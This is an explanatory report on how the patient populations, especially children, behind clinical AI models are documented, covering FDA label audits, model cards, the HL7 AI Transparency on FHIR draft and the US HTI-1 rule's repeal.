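Laborie and colleagues' review cites the higher total from *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024). Brewster's team read the FDA's approval documents and counted any device explicitly authorised for patients under 18. Zapotoczny and colleagues read only the indications-for-use statement, a short passage describing what a device is for, and separated labels with specific ages from labels with general wording such as "patients of all ages".

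| | Brewster and colleagues | Zapotoczny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices examined | 876, up to March 2024 | 948, up to November 2024 |
| For children, with specific ages | 149, apparently including all-ages labels | 42 |
| For all ages, with no specific ages | counted in the row above | 102 |
| For adults only | 292 | 237 |
| No mention | 435 (of children) | 565 (of any age) |

The 42 and the 102 add up to 144, close to 149. Brewster and colleagues do not spell out how they classified all-ages labels, but the near match suggests that they counted them as labels for children. The two teams therefore roughly agree on the facts. About 15–17% of devices have a label that allows use on children, and only 4% have one that gives the children's ages. (The right-hand column is two short of 948, probably because two devices are for use before birth.)

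They differ more on how many labels do not settle the matter. The later list has only 72 more devices in total but 130 more in the bottom row. Brewster and colleagues read more of each document, so they may have found age limits that were missing from the indications statement. If so, a clinician who reads only that statement will sometimes miss an age limit.

The 102 all-ages labels are the hardest to interpret. Ninety-three are for radiology products. None of the 102 devices listed a clinical trial registration number, which Zapotoczny and colleagues could have used to check whether any children took part. This is weak evidence that nobody tested the devices on children, because only 2.8% of all the devices listed a trial number, so we would expect about three among these 102. But the label alone gives a clinician no reason to think that a device was tested on children.

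Labels are also hard to search. Only 22 of the 948 gave numbers for both the lower and upper age limits. Another 134 gave one number and a phrase such as "and older", and 224 used general words such as "adult patients". The FDA's list has no field for age, so Zapotoczny and colleagues wrote a program to extract the text of each PDF, used a language model to find the relevant passage, and had people check the result. A clinician who wants to know which chest X-ray programs are for two-year-olds has to open the files one at a time.

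### What "one in five" measured

Brewster and colleagues counted 149 devices as labelled for children. For 28 of them (19%), the documents reported children in the validation population. Manufacturers validated another 22 only on adults. For the remaining 99, the documents did not make clear whether any children were included, although they gave some information about age for four of these devices.

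Brewster and colleagues counted validation data only, but some reports presented their result as a finding about training. Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 20% of AI devices for children used pediatric data to train* did so in its title. *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven't been tested in children*, from the researchers' own institution, Boston Children's Hospital, has a headline about testing, but its text claims that only one in five of the devices "incorporated pediatric data into their algorithms". Nobody has counted how many of the 149 models were trained on children's data, and the public documents probably would not allow such a count.

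The mistake matters because a good test on children can show whether a model works for them even if it was trained on adults, and training a model on children doesn't replace that test.

The 19% could also understate or overstate how much testing included children. Brewster and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers may have tested more devices on children and published the results outside the FDA's files. But the researchers recorded only whether a validation population included any children, so a device tested on three teenagers would count the same as one tested on 3,000 infants. Twelve devices without a label for children had children in their validation data, so the label doesn't reliably show whether a device was tested on children either.

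Boston Children's Hospital reports that the researchers recommend checking a device's documentation before using it on a child. But the FDA's documents included information about the validation patients' ages for only 242 of the 876 devices (28%). For the rest, a clinician would need the user manual or an answer from the manufacturer.

### Who counts as a child?

Even a label or study that uses the word "paediatric" leaves room for doubt, because US authorities draw the line at different ages.

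| Authority or purpose | Who counts as a child |
|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Anyone under 22 |
| FDA, drugs | Ages 0 to 16 |
| Federal rules on research | Anyone too young to consent to the treatment or procedure, which depends on the state; the limit can be 18, 19 or 21 |
| ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register | Anyone under 18 |

The FDA therefore counts a 20-year-old as a child for devices but as an adult for drugs. Both audits of AI devices used the usual clinical limit of 18 instead of the FDA's device definition. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 AI devices whose indications included patients under 22, but 74 of those were only for people aged 18 and over. Excluding those 74 leaves the 42 devices in the table above.

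*Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* (Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows how far the documents on a single device can disagree. It looked at 101 high-risk devices, such as implants and laboratory tests, that the FDA had reported to Congress as paediatric between 2008 and 2017. The devices were not chosen for using AI, but the same labelling rules apply to devices that do. Fifty-one were only for people aged 18 and over. Manufacturers had included people under 18 in their studies of only 33 devices, and for each of two of those devices, the only participant under 18 was a 17-year-old.

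Seven of the devices were indicated for patients under 18, although the published summaries of their evidence described only adults or gave no ages. The indications for another 42 devices did not mention age, yet the FDA told Congress that 22 of these were suitable for people aged 18 and over. A clinician could get a different answer about the same device depending on which official document they read.

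One cause is that US labelling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, do not require an age range. Zapotoczny and colleagues recommend first asking whether each device could benefit anyone aged 17 or younger, then setting specific limits that match the evidence. They point out that weight or stage of development may sometimes be a better limit than age. Six of the AI devices in the 2026 audit already had limits of this kind, such as a weight above 10 kg and a height of 110 cm.

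### Published studies seldom give results by age

If the label doesn't help, a clinician can search for independent studies of the product. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 79 (14%) reported the number of patients in at least two age groups, 67 (12%) reported the product's performance by age group, and only 40 (7%) reported both. Since an age group can be "over 65", these figures overstate how often a clinician would find results for children.

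More recent studies were more likely to give patient numbers by age, but not clearly more likely to give results by age. More than half of the products (135) had a single study, while the Lunit chest X-ray program had 34, of which 16 gave results for at least one subgroup defined by age, sex or ethnicity.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found a similar gap in the package inserts of products approved in Japan. No product had performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity, but three had separate figures for different makes of scanner. For one program that finds lung nodules, sensitivity ranged from 65% on one manufacturer's machines to 69% on another's. Manufacturers can therefore break results down when they choose to, and the differences between adults and children described earlier were often much larger than four percentage points.

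An overall figure gives almost no protection to a small group. Walston and colleagues use a simple formula to find the worst result that an overall sensitivity could conceal:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ (the group's share of the patients)

If researchers test a model on 1,000 patients who have a disease, 100 of them children, and report a sensitivity of 90%, the model missed 100 patients. Those could be the 100 children, in which case the model found the disease in every adult and in no child. With an overall sensitivity of 95%, it would have missed 50 patients, so it must have found the disease in at least half of the children. The limit is higher for a group as large as women, who made up 47% of patients in the average study of the Lunit program. An overall sensitivity of 84% would guarantee a sensitivity of at least 66% among them. These are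 worst cases that a real model would rarely reach, but they show why a clinician cannot infer performance in children from a good overall result in a mostly adult study.

Reporting results by age would not be enough if the groups were too small. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 139 patients with the disease in each group to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. If one patient in ten has the disease, each group needs about 1,400 patients. They estimate that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small to compare men with women, and children are usually a much smaller group than either.

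### Risk scores that do not go through device review

Many of the models clinicians see every day are not on the FDA's list. These include scores in the health record that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, deterioration or readmission. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology policy office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to predict inpatients' risks or how their health would change. According to *Are hospitals actually using AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review), 80% of hospitals used models from their record software supplier, and 50% used models they had built themselves.

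The best-studied supplier is Epic Systems, whose record software has about 41% of the US inpatient market. Epic gives its customers a short document on each model, called a model brief. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Lu, Callahan and colleagues compared the March 2021 versions of 12 briefs with 15 published guidelines on what developers should report. The guidelines listed 220 different items in total, and the typical brief contained 39% of those that applied.

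That percentage makes the briefs look worse than they were, because 77 of the 220 items appeared in only one guideline and no developer could reasonably be expected to cover them all. Every brief gave the model's intended use and AUROC. The gaps were in the items that matter most for spotting a mismatch between the model and a clinician's patients. At most half of the briefs described a test on outside data, and they often left out results for subgroups of patients. Epic updated its documentation after the researchers shared their findings, so the 39% figure is out of date.

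Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the company was giving users documentation inside the record system. This included source attributes, which are facts about a predictive tool that the US rule HTI-1 required certified record software to supply. Epic's testing tools also let a hospital split a model's results by patient group. A clinician at a hospital that uses Epic may therefore be able to look up more about a sepsis score than about an FDA-authorised imaging program.

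According to the same document, Epic protects privacy by removing or obscuring demographic information in its development data when the information is unnecessary and removal is feasible. As with the public image collections, this could leave fewer records of who the patients were. That depends on whether Epic considers age necessary, as it presumably does for most clinical models.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals. The review combined 22 studies that tested the models elsewhere. Epic had reported an AUROC between 76% and 83% for its sepsis model, but the average in the outside studies was 65%. In one of those studies, which covered nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 54% to 72%. The AUROC for Epic's deterioration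 score fell much less, from 80% in Epic's own studies to 79% in outside ones. Even an accurate brief can therefore be a poor guide to how a model performs at the clinician's own hospital.

Hospitals can run Epic's models as supplied or first adjust them using their own patients' data. Two hospitals may then use models with the same name but different training populations, so a single description from the vendor would not fit both.

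Local testing can fill some of these gaps. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had checked it for accuracy and 74% for bias, though ASTP adds that fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives lower figures for 2023, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, but these count only tests on the hospital's own data, so the difference may not mean that practice improved. A test for bias may cover sex and ethnicity but leave out age.

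There may be no public document about a model that the hospital built itself. But unlike the user of a commercial product, the clinician may work in the same building as the model's developers. If the developers kept the training records, they can count the patients of each age in an afternoon.

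## How can population information be attached to a model and travel with its output?

A developer can describe a model's populations in a short document called a model card, and a hospital's software can link it to each result the model produces. The health record standard for making this link was still a working draft in autumn 2026. The draft provides a link to the card but no age range that a computer could compare with a patient's age.

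### Model cards and labels

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues proposed the model card, a short structured statement of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. A year later Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University designed Model Facts, a label for clinicians. A template from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), *Model Facts* (2025), has lines for the target population, the place and period of the training data, the version and the date of the last update. It also has a line for "Locale", which is useful when two hospitals run different versions of the same model.

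The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, drew on both formats for its longer Applied Model Card. CHAI (2024) released a first draft for comment, and its registry page for the *Applied Model Card* still offers the card as a draft. CHAI matched many of the fields to the US HTI-1 rule, but the government has since dropped that rule's model-card requirement, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

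Two of the card's fields are directly relevant to mismatches: "Targeted patient population" and "Cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases". In the second, CHAI asks developers to describe any "patient populations where the use of this solution is cautioned or discouraged". The card also has separate fields for training and validation. CHAI asks developers who was included in and excluded from the training data and what their demographic make-up was, including dates of birth, and asks for a description of the test data.

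A developer can fill in the card and still leave out most of what a children's doctor needs. CHAI's own example card describes a triage tool made by Aidoc that checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain. The target population is patients aged 18 and over. The out-of-scope field limits the tool to triage and to trained specialists but does not mention children. Aidoc trained, tuned and validated the model on over 10,000 scans, but the card does not give the ages of the training patients.

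The card gives a mean age of 65.1 years for the test cases, with a standard deviation of 18.8. If the ages followed a bell curve, only about 7 of the 220 cases came from people under 30. Aidoc found no statistically significant link between accuracy and age, but a test with so few young adults could easily miss one. CHAI notes that it released the draft while the example was still under review.

The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) advises doctors reading such cards to look for groups the tool is not meant for, such as children, and to ask further questions if the developer lists no exclusions. It also advises caution about a claim of "no notable biases" if the developer gives no results for subgroups. Aidoc's card has "None" under known biases and no accuracy figures for any age group.

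### A sentence for a person or a field for a computer

A radiologist understands "patients 18 and over" at once, but software has to find the number, recognise "and over" as a lower limit and assume that the unit is years. Another developer might write "adults" or "not for paediatric use", which contain no number. The FDA labels that Zapotoczny and colleagues sorted by age had the same problem.

A coded field stores the model's age range in a form that software can read without guessing. It might hold a minimum age of 18, the unit "years" and no maximum. Software can then calculate the patient's age from the date of birth and compare it with the minimum.

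Developers can fill in CHAI's card as an XML file, a format that marks where each field begins and ends. A computer can then find the target population field, but in the Aidoc example that field still contains a phrase. An experimental format, Bridge2AI's *Model_Card*, adds structured accuracy figures, each with a confidence interval and the name of the "slice" of data it applies to. These are easier for a computer to use, though a slice named "children" would still need age limits. A language model could extract limits from prose, but it might misread them and could not supply an age that the developer never recorded.

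### How the FHIR guide links a result to a card

HL7 International sets standards for exchanging health data. Its most widely used modern standard is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), in which software exchanges health records as small structured units called resources. A resource might describe a patient, a blood result or a piece of equipment. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a draft guide to marking resources that AI has helped to produce.

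Suppose a program reads a four-year-old's chest X-ray and saves "enlarged heart" as a finding in the child's record. HL7's *Requirements*, which sets the guide's rules, describes four pieces of information that can link this finding to the population the program was trained on.

The software that saves the finding first labels it with the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The code goes in the same place in every type of resource, so any other system can tell that AI was involved. It does not identify the model, or show how much of the finding came from AI or whether a doctor checked it. If AI produced only part of a resource, such as the conclusion of a report, the software can mark that part as well.

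The provenance record shows where the finding came from. It can include the date, the AI system, the data and instructions the system received, and the name of anyone who reviewed the result.

The device entry identifies the AI system. The guide uses FHIR's existing resource for medical equipment to record the program's name, manufacturer, model number and version.

The model card has its own entry, which contains either the card or a web address for it. The guide supports CHAI's format and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and does not favour either. Both the device entry and the provenance record can point to the card.

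To find out whether the program was trained on data from four-year-olds, a doctor would go from the finding to the provenance record, then to the device entry, the card's entry and the card itself, and read the sentence about patients.

### What the draft requires

Only the label is mandatory for every result.

| Part | Mandatory in the current draft? |
|---|---|
| Label saying that AI was involved | Yes, on every resource that AI influenced |
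| Provenance record | No, unless a local policy or another standard calls for it |
| Device entry | Only as part of a provenance record |
| Model card | No |

The device and model-card rows also draw on the edition that HL7's members voted on. In that edition, *StructureDefinition AI Provenance* requires a provenance record to name the AI device but leaves the model card optional. Software that receives a result must recognise the label but may ignore the provenance. A hospital could therefore follow the guide in full and pass on the child's finding with no information about the model except that it exists.

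HL7's *General Guidance*, an earlier version of the text, strongly recommended labels but did not require them, because they could have adverse effects in some uses. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) reports that John Moehrke, one of the HL7 editors, later argued that without labels, software would have to search for a provenance record every time. The change log of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* now lists the label as always required.

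The vote (a "ballot" in HL7's terms) had closed by the end of January 2026, according to CHAI (2026). In August the editors were still working through the comments and aiming to publish a "standard for trial use", which developers test before HL7 finalises it. The current draft is labelled version 1.0.0 for trial use, but HL7 marks it as a working copy, not an authorised publication. The draft relies on an HL7 package dated 28 October 2026, so it probably dates from then or later.

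The guide has no computable age range. HL7's *Artifacts Summary*, from a slightly earlier build, lists structures for the device, the card, the prompt and the provenance, but none for a population. HL7's *Logical Model* (2025), a draft from August 2025, divided the card into five fields, including the card's name and the type of model, but none was for patients. The later *Artifacts Summary* does not include this structure.

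In HL7's *Example DocumentReference*, a computer receives two web links to the Aidoc card, one to an XML file and one to a PDF. An early European draft hosted by HL7 Austria also links to the card as a document. Both designs let developers use whichever card format they prefer, so software cannot rely on finding an age limit in a known place.

The guide could still help after someone discovers an error. Suppose a hospital learns that version 3.2 of a program fails in babies. Staff can search for every result from version 3.2 and pick out those of patients who were under two at the time, but only if someone chose to record the results' provenance. The editors list this kind of search among the guide's main uses.

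Developers can put the guide into practice quickly. Malte Sussdorff of the German company cognovis applied it to software for two medical practices with about ten doctors. He told the editors that planning the change with an AI agent took about an hour and building it took a day. At that point his software recorded provenance but not labels, so it would not have met the rule the editors later adopted.

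### Images and alerts

Much health data travels in other formats, and the guide does not yet cover HL7's older standards, which many hospitals still use. Medical images travel as DICOM files, which can hold the patient's age and, when software has outlined or measured something, the algorithm's name and version.

The CDS Hooks standard lets a health record system request advice from an outside service while a clinician is working. The service returns a short message with a summary, an urgency level and a named source, which can include a web link. The established versions of DICOM and CDS Hooks have no dedicated field for the ages of a model's training or validation patients. A developer could link a CDS Hooks message to a model card, but the receiving software would have the same difficulty reading the card.

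### A record for an adult chest X-ray model

A more useful record would store the population as numbers and fixed codes. The example below is for a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lung on adults' chest X-rays.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2, released 2 March 2026 |
| Cut-off | Flags scores above 0.30 |
| Intended population | Minimum age 18 years, no maximum |
| Excluded from intended use | Pregnancy; X-rays from portable machines |
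| Training population | 100,000 patients at four hospitals, 2016–2023 |
| Excluded from training | Under 12 years; pregnancy |
| Validation population | 5,700 patients at two other hospitals, 2024 |
| Excluded from validation | Under 18 years; pregnancy |

A second part of the record breaks down the training and validation populations by age. The last three columns apply only to the validation patients, and the bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

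| Age at X-ray | Training patients | Validation patients | With collapsed lung | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–23 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2–11 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 12–17 years | 240 | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 18–39 years | 21,000 | 1,500 | 150 | 92% (87–95%) | 95% |
| 40–64 years | 43,000 | 2,400 | 240 | 90% (86–93%) | 94% |
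| 65–79 years | 27,760 | 1,500 | 150 | 90% (84–94%) | 92% |
| 80 and over | 6,000 | 300 | 30 | 70% (52–83%) | 85% |
| Unknown | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The program found 510 of the 570 collapsed lungs in the test, an overall sensitivity of 89%. A clinician who saw only that figure would miss the much lower result in people aged 80 and over. The wide interval for that group also matters, because 30 cases are too few to tell whether the program finds half or four-fifths of their collapsed lungs.

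The record counts patients, not images, since one patient with 50 X-rays would otherwise look like 50 patients. It uses each patient's age at the time of the X-ray, because someone scanned as a child in 2016 may be an adult now. It also distinguishes zero from unknown, because a blank could mean either that the data included no babies or that nobody checked. With many public image collections, a developer would have to write "unknown" for everyone.

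Some developers may resist giving so much detail. On its card, Aidoc treats the names of its partner hospitals and the exact size of its training data as confidential. A developer with the same concern could give the percentage of training patients in each age band, which would reveal neither. But readers need counts for the validation patients to judge how reliable the accuracy figures are.

HL7's FHIR standard already has a resource called Group that could hold most of this population information. It can describe a set of people by coded characteristics, including number ranges and exclusions. Getting developers to agree on age bands and collect the figures will probably be harder than representing the data.

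### What goes wrong with "adults and children"

Suppose the developer had recorded the program's population only as "adults and children". That would be true, because 240 of the training patients were under 18, but it would not distinguish between three patients in very different positions.

| Patient | "Adults and children" | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of 8 months | Included | Nobody under 12 in training or under 18 in testing; outside the intended population |
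| Boy of 16 | Included | 240 patients aged 12–17 in training, none in testing; outside the intended population |
| Woman of 84 | Included | Her age group was in both, but with a sensitivity of about 70% |

The mistake is most serious for the baby, because adult-trained models often do worst on infants. Software that compared "child" with "adults and children" would find a match and give no warning. A record marked "adults only" would be slightly wrong about the training data, but it would lead to the right caution for both younger patients.

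The phrase also leaves out whether the children were included in training, testing or both, so readers can't tell whether anyone has measured how well the program works for them. The developer's definition of a child is also unclear.

### Keeping the record up to date

A card describes one version of a model, but developers change their models often. Aidoc's card is for version 2 of its tool, released in May 2022, and the company reports that it retrains each model several times over a product's life. The AMA guide advises doctors to ask questions if a developer does not explain how it will manage updates and tell clinicians about them.

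Which parts of the record need updating depends on what the developer changes. If the developer of the invented program lowers its cut-off from 0.30 to 0.20, the training population stays the same, but the sensitivity and specificity for every age group need replacing. If the developer retrains the program on new patients, the training counts change too, and the old test results describe a program that is no longer in use. Showing the old figures under a new version number would be worse than showing none, because they would look current.

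Local retraining creates a new model with its own record. Suppose a hospital retrains version 3.2 on 4,000 of its own patients, 900 of them aged 12 to 17. Adding these to the developer's figures would give 1,140 teenagers out of 104,000 patients, or about 1%. That total could mislead, because the last round of training may affect the model far more than its share of the patients suggests. The record should therefore list the two rounds separately. It should also label the developer's accuracy figures as results for the original model until the hospital has tested its own version. The hospital should test it on adults as well as teenagers, because retraining may have changed the results for both.

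In FHIR, the hospital could create a separate device entry for each model version and link each entry to its own model card. The provenance record would then show which version produced each result. HL7 recommends linking a device entry to a card only if the device is always used with that card.

If someone replaces the file at a linked web address, a doctor who looks into a result from 2026 might open a card written in 2028. The links in HL7's example lead to the main copy of a shared online folder, whose contents CHAI can change. The guide also lets a hospital store the card itself, which would preserve the text as it was when the model produced the result. A permanent address for each version would do the same.

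Model cards can also be filed under the wrong category. The ballot edition of HL7's *StructureDefinition AI ModelCard* requires each model card to carry the category code for an input prompt, apparently by mistake. Software that searched for prompts by category would also have returned model cards.

### General-purpose language models

The record above does not work for a general-purpose language model, because the model learns mainly from text and not from a defined group of patients. A textbook chapter on newborns describes no particular baby, and the same case report may appear on many websites, so nobody can count the patients in such a collection by age. CHAI says its card is meant for medical applications built on general foundation models, not for the foundation models themselves. The card has a field for the name and version of the underlying model.

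For such an application, the training entry should read "cannot be stated as patients", which differs from both zero and unknown. Clinicians then have to rely mostly on the validation population. A developer of a tool that drafts discharge letters could test it on letters for patients in each age band and report how often it gave a wrong drug dose. If the developer had also trained the model further on hospital records, it could count the patients in those records and list them as a separate round of training.

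An application's behaviour depends on both the language model and the prompt, the written instructions that the developer or clinician supplies, so the model's version number alone does not identify the application. Removing the instruction "check the dose against the child's weight", for example, changes the tool even though the model stays the same. HL7's guide gives the prompt its own entry and version, so a hospital can later find the results that a faulty prompt affected. The accuracy figures in the record should apply to a named combination of model and prompt.

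Many applications also pass data through several models in turn. Sussdorff's software converts a doctor's speech to text, hides details that could identify the patient, and then uses a language model to suggest health record entries for the doctor to approve. The FHIR guide gives no instructions for such chains, and in August 2026 Moehrke planned to add a note that this version does not cover them. Sussdorff's team handles this by saving the transcript as a separate resource with its own provenance record.

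Each model in a chain can have a different training population. A speech program trained on adult voices might wrongly transcribe a child's description of pain, and the language model would then receive the wrong words. A card for the language model alone would not show the source of that error.

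## What do regulators require developers to disclose?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires every developer of a clinical AI model to state the ages of the patients in its training data. HTI-1, a US rule for health record software, came closest, but the US government has repealed the relevant part, effective 28 December. US device law does not require developers to state an age range. Under European device law, manufacturers must specify which patients a device is meant for. The EU's AI Act also contains requirements for training data, which are due to apply later.

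### What HTI-1 asked for

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, called ASTP for part of this period) sets the criteria for federal certification of health record software. Certification is voluntary, but *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that certified systems support more than 96% of US hospitals. Changing the criteria could therefore affect many of the risk scores built into hospital records. ONC changed them in a rule called HTI-1, which it finalised in December 2023, and developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply.

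HTI-1 listed 31 source attributes for predictive tools, from the name of the funder to the schedule for updates. Seven directly concerned the intended, training or validation population, according to the rule text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024). The right-hand column below gives possible entries for an invented sepsis score trained on adults.

| Source attribute | Possible entry |
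|---|---|
| Intended patient population | Hospital inpatients aged 18 and over |
| Tasks, situations or populations for which users should be cautious | Children; pregnancy |
| Inclusion and exclusion criteria for the training data | Admissions from 2018 to 2022; nobody under 18 |
| Use of date of birth, sex, race and other listed characteristics as inputs | Uses date of birth and sex |
| How well the training data represented people by those characteristics | Number of patients in each age band |
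| Relevance of the training data to the place of use | Three city teaching hospitals, no rural ones |
| How well the outside test data represented people by those characteristics | Number of patients in each age band, or "not available" |

A hospital reviewer who read these entries would know not to run the score on a child, but a developer could comply with HTI-1 and disclose much less. HTI-1 required developers to describe how well their data represented patients by, "at a minimum", the characteristics that the tool used as inputs. If a score did not use date of birth, its developer could leave age out of the description. Yet a clinician might need that information most for such a score, because it cannot adjust directly for a patient's age. The inclusion criteria would usually reveal that a developer had deliberately excluded children, but not that a dataset open to all ages contained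 only six.

The software could also show 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, including all four on outside testing. A developer that had never tested its tool on another hospital's patients could comply by saying so. This would still help a buyer, who might otherwise assume someone had done the test.

HTI-1 required record developers to supply complete and current descriptions only for tools they supplied as part of their certified software. For other tools, such as a score that a hospital had built itself, the software needed places to record the attributes, but no one had to fill them in. The requirement also didn't cover a chest X-ray program that a hospital bought separately from another company, so HTI-1 did little about the imaging errors for which the evidence in children is strongest.

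Many clinicians may never have had access to the descriptions. The software had to make them available to "a limited set of identified users", which could mean a committee and not the doctors on a ward. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists three ways developers could provide the text: on the screen, behind a click or on a linked page. ONC asked for plain-language text. It did not require a coded age range, or require software to compare the patient's age with the intended population and warn of a mismatch.

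### What HTI-5 removes and when

ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025 as part of a larger rule, HTI-5. According to ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the office planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model-card requirements, ONC's name for the source attributes and related duties. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC therefore gave up many of its planned cuts during the consultation but kept the repeal of the model-card requirements.

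The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three sets of amendments that follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office review for Congress. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the repeal, gives the December date for the model-card change. The model-card duty is therefore still law in early December, but developers have little reason to improve their descriptions with three weeks left.

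Pennic lists the deleted paragraphs, which cover the source attributes, users' access to them, and risk management. The risk management requirements made developers analyse and reduce the risks of each predictive tool they supplied. Developers also no longer have to keep reviewing and updating this material. HTI-5 does not forbid model cards, so developers that already publish them can continue.

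The rest of the decision-support criterion appears to remain in place. Certified software must still let selected users switch on predictive tools and tools based on fixed rules. The fixed-rule tools must be able to use several kinds of patient data, including at least one demographic item. If that item is date of birth, a hospital could build its own age check. The software must also let clinicians give feedback on fixed-rule tools and record what they did in response, so the hospital could count how often they followed the check's advice.

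### Why ONC dropped the requirement

In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC said HTI-1 would benefit clinicians by supporting their access to information on how developers build and test decision tools. By the end of 2025, ONC had concluded that clinicians were not using that information. It argued that most lacked the time or technical background, and that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed a source attribute. The California Department of Justice (2026) quotes both points in its objection to the proposal.

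ONC also found no public evidence that HTI-1 had improved care. Healthcare Dive quotes the office's two examples of possible evidence: hospitals removing untested algorithms, or testing an algorithm on their own data.

This lack of evidence is a weak argument for repeal. The requirement had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it. Hospitals have little reason to publish records of who opened a help page, and would be unlikely to announce that they had rejected a tool after reading its card. But California gave no figures for use of the cards, so neither side has shown how often people read them.

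ONC expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year. The headline figure of $1.55 billion in Pennic's news report is the present value of those savings if they continue forever, discounted at 7% a year ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07 is about $1.54 billion). Both figures cover the whole rule, so they do not show how much developers were spending on model cards.

ONC also cited complaints from developers of certified record software that other companies selling similar AI did not face the same duty. It considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care, according to Nonalgorithmic. The record developers' trade body, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the final rule in general terms but did not mention model cards in its statement.

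### Who the cards were for

*Nonalgorithmic* reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the model-card proposal. Some argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind, because the cards mainly served the hospital teams that buy AI tools, approve them and check their safety.

This answers the point about busy clinicians well. A purchasing committee might read a card once, see that the developer intended the tool for adults, and have the hospital's technicians switch it off for everyone under 18. Every child admitted afterwards would benefit, even if no doctor opened the card. Counting how often clinicians open cards would not measure this benefit.

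California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, objected on similar grounds in February 2026. His office had been asking hospitals since 2022 how they checked decision tools for racial and ethnic bias. Many hospitals relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models. Bonta also cited a CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. He argued that if some clinicians found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve the cards.

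Bonta's evidence supports the claim that hospitals need information more strongly than the claim that HTI-1 supplied it. His inquiry began more than two years before the rule took effect. The survey respondents belonged to an organisation that promotes model cards, and people can consider transparency important without reading a card. His examples of harm concern race and income, not children, though he includes age among the characteristics the law protects.

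Repeal also affects hospitals' own legal duties. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by health care providers, and its regulation requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs measuring age, race, sex and certain other characteristics. Bonta argued that hospitals would find this much harder without model cards. The regulation is a poor substitute for HTI-1 as a source of information about age, because it puts the duty on the hospital rather than the developer and its wording covers tools that use age as an input. An X-ray program whose only input is the image could fall outside it.

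Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to demand them again with every update. A small hospital group may lack the bargaining power to insist, and a general hospital that treats mostly adults may not think to ask about children.

### US device law

The FDA does not require the same facts, which weakens ONC's argument about overlap. The summary that accompanies most applications for AI devices must describe the intended patients "where appropriate", but Zapotoczny and colleagues noted that US rules on device labels do not require an age range.

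Another US law requires manufacturers of certain high-risk devices to tell the FDA which groups of children have the condition that the device treats or diagnoses, and how many there are, if that information is readily available. This information shows how many children might benefit, but not whether the manufacturer tested the device on any. The requirement doesn't apply to most AI devices, because they reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a route for devices similar to one already on sale.

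The FDA's guidance goes further. A draft issued in January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that labelling describe the intended patients, the source and demographic make-up of the development data, and the model's known limits. It also recommends reporting performance in relevant subgroups and includes a sample model card. A developer that followed all of this advice would give clinicians most of what they need to recognise a mismatch between their patients and the training data. But FDA guidance does not bind companies, even when final, so clinicians cannot count on finding this information on the label, although FDA reviewers can press companies for it.

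A law that Congress passed in 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses X-rays therefore cannot be excluded, but software that suggests a treatment from a patient's notes and blood results may be.

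The FDA's 2022 guidance on this exemption recommends that developers state the intended patient population and describe their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients. Developers should also name any subgroups in which the software is untested, according to the guidance. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation.

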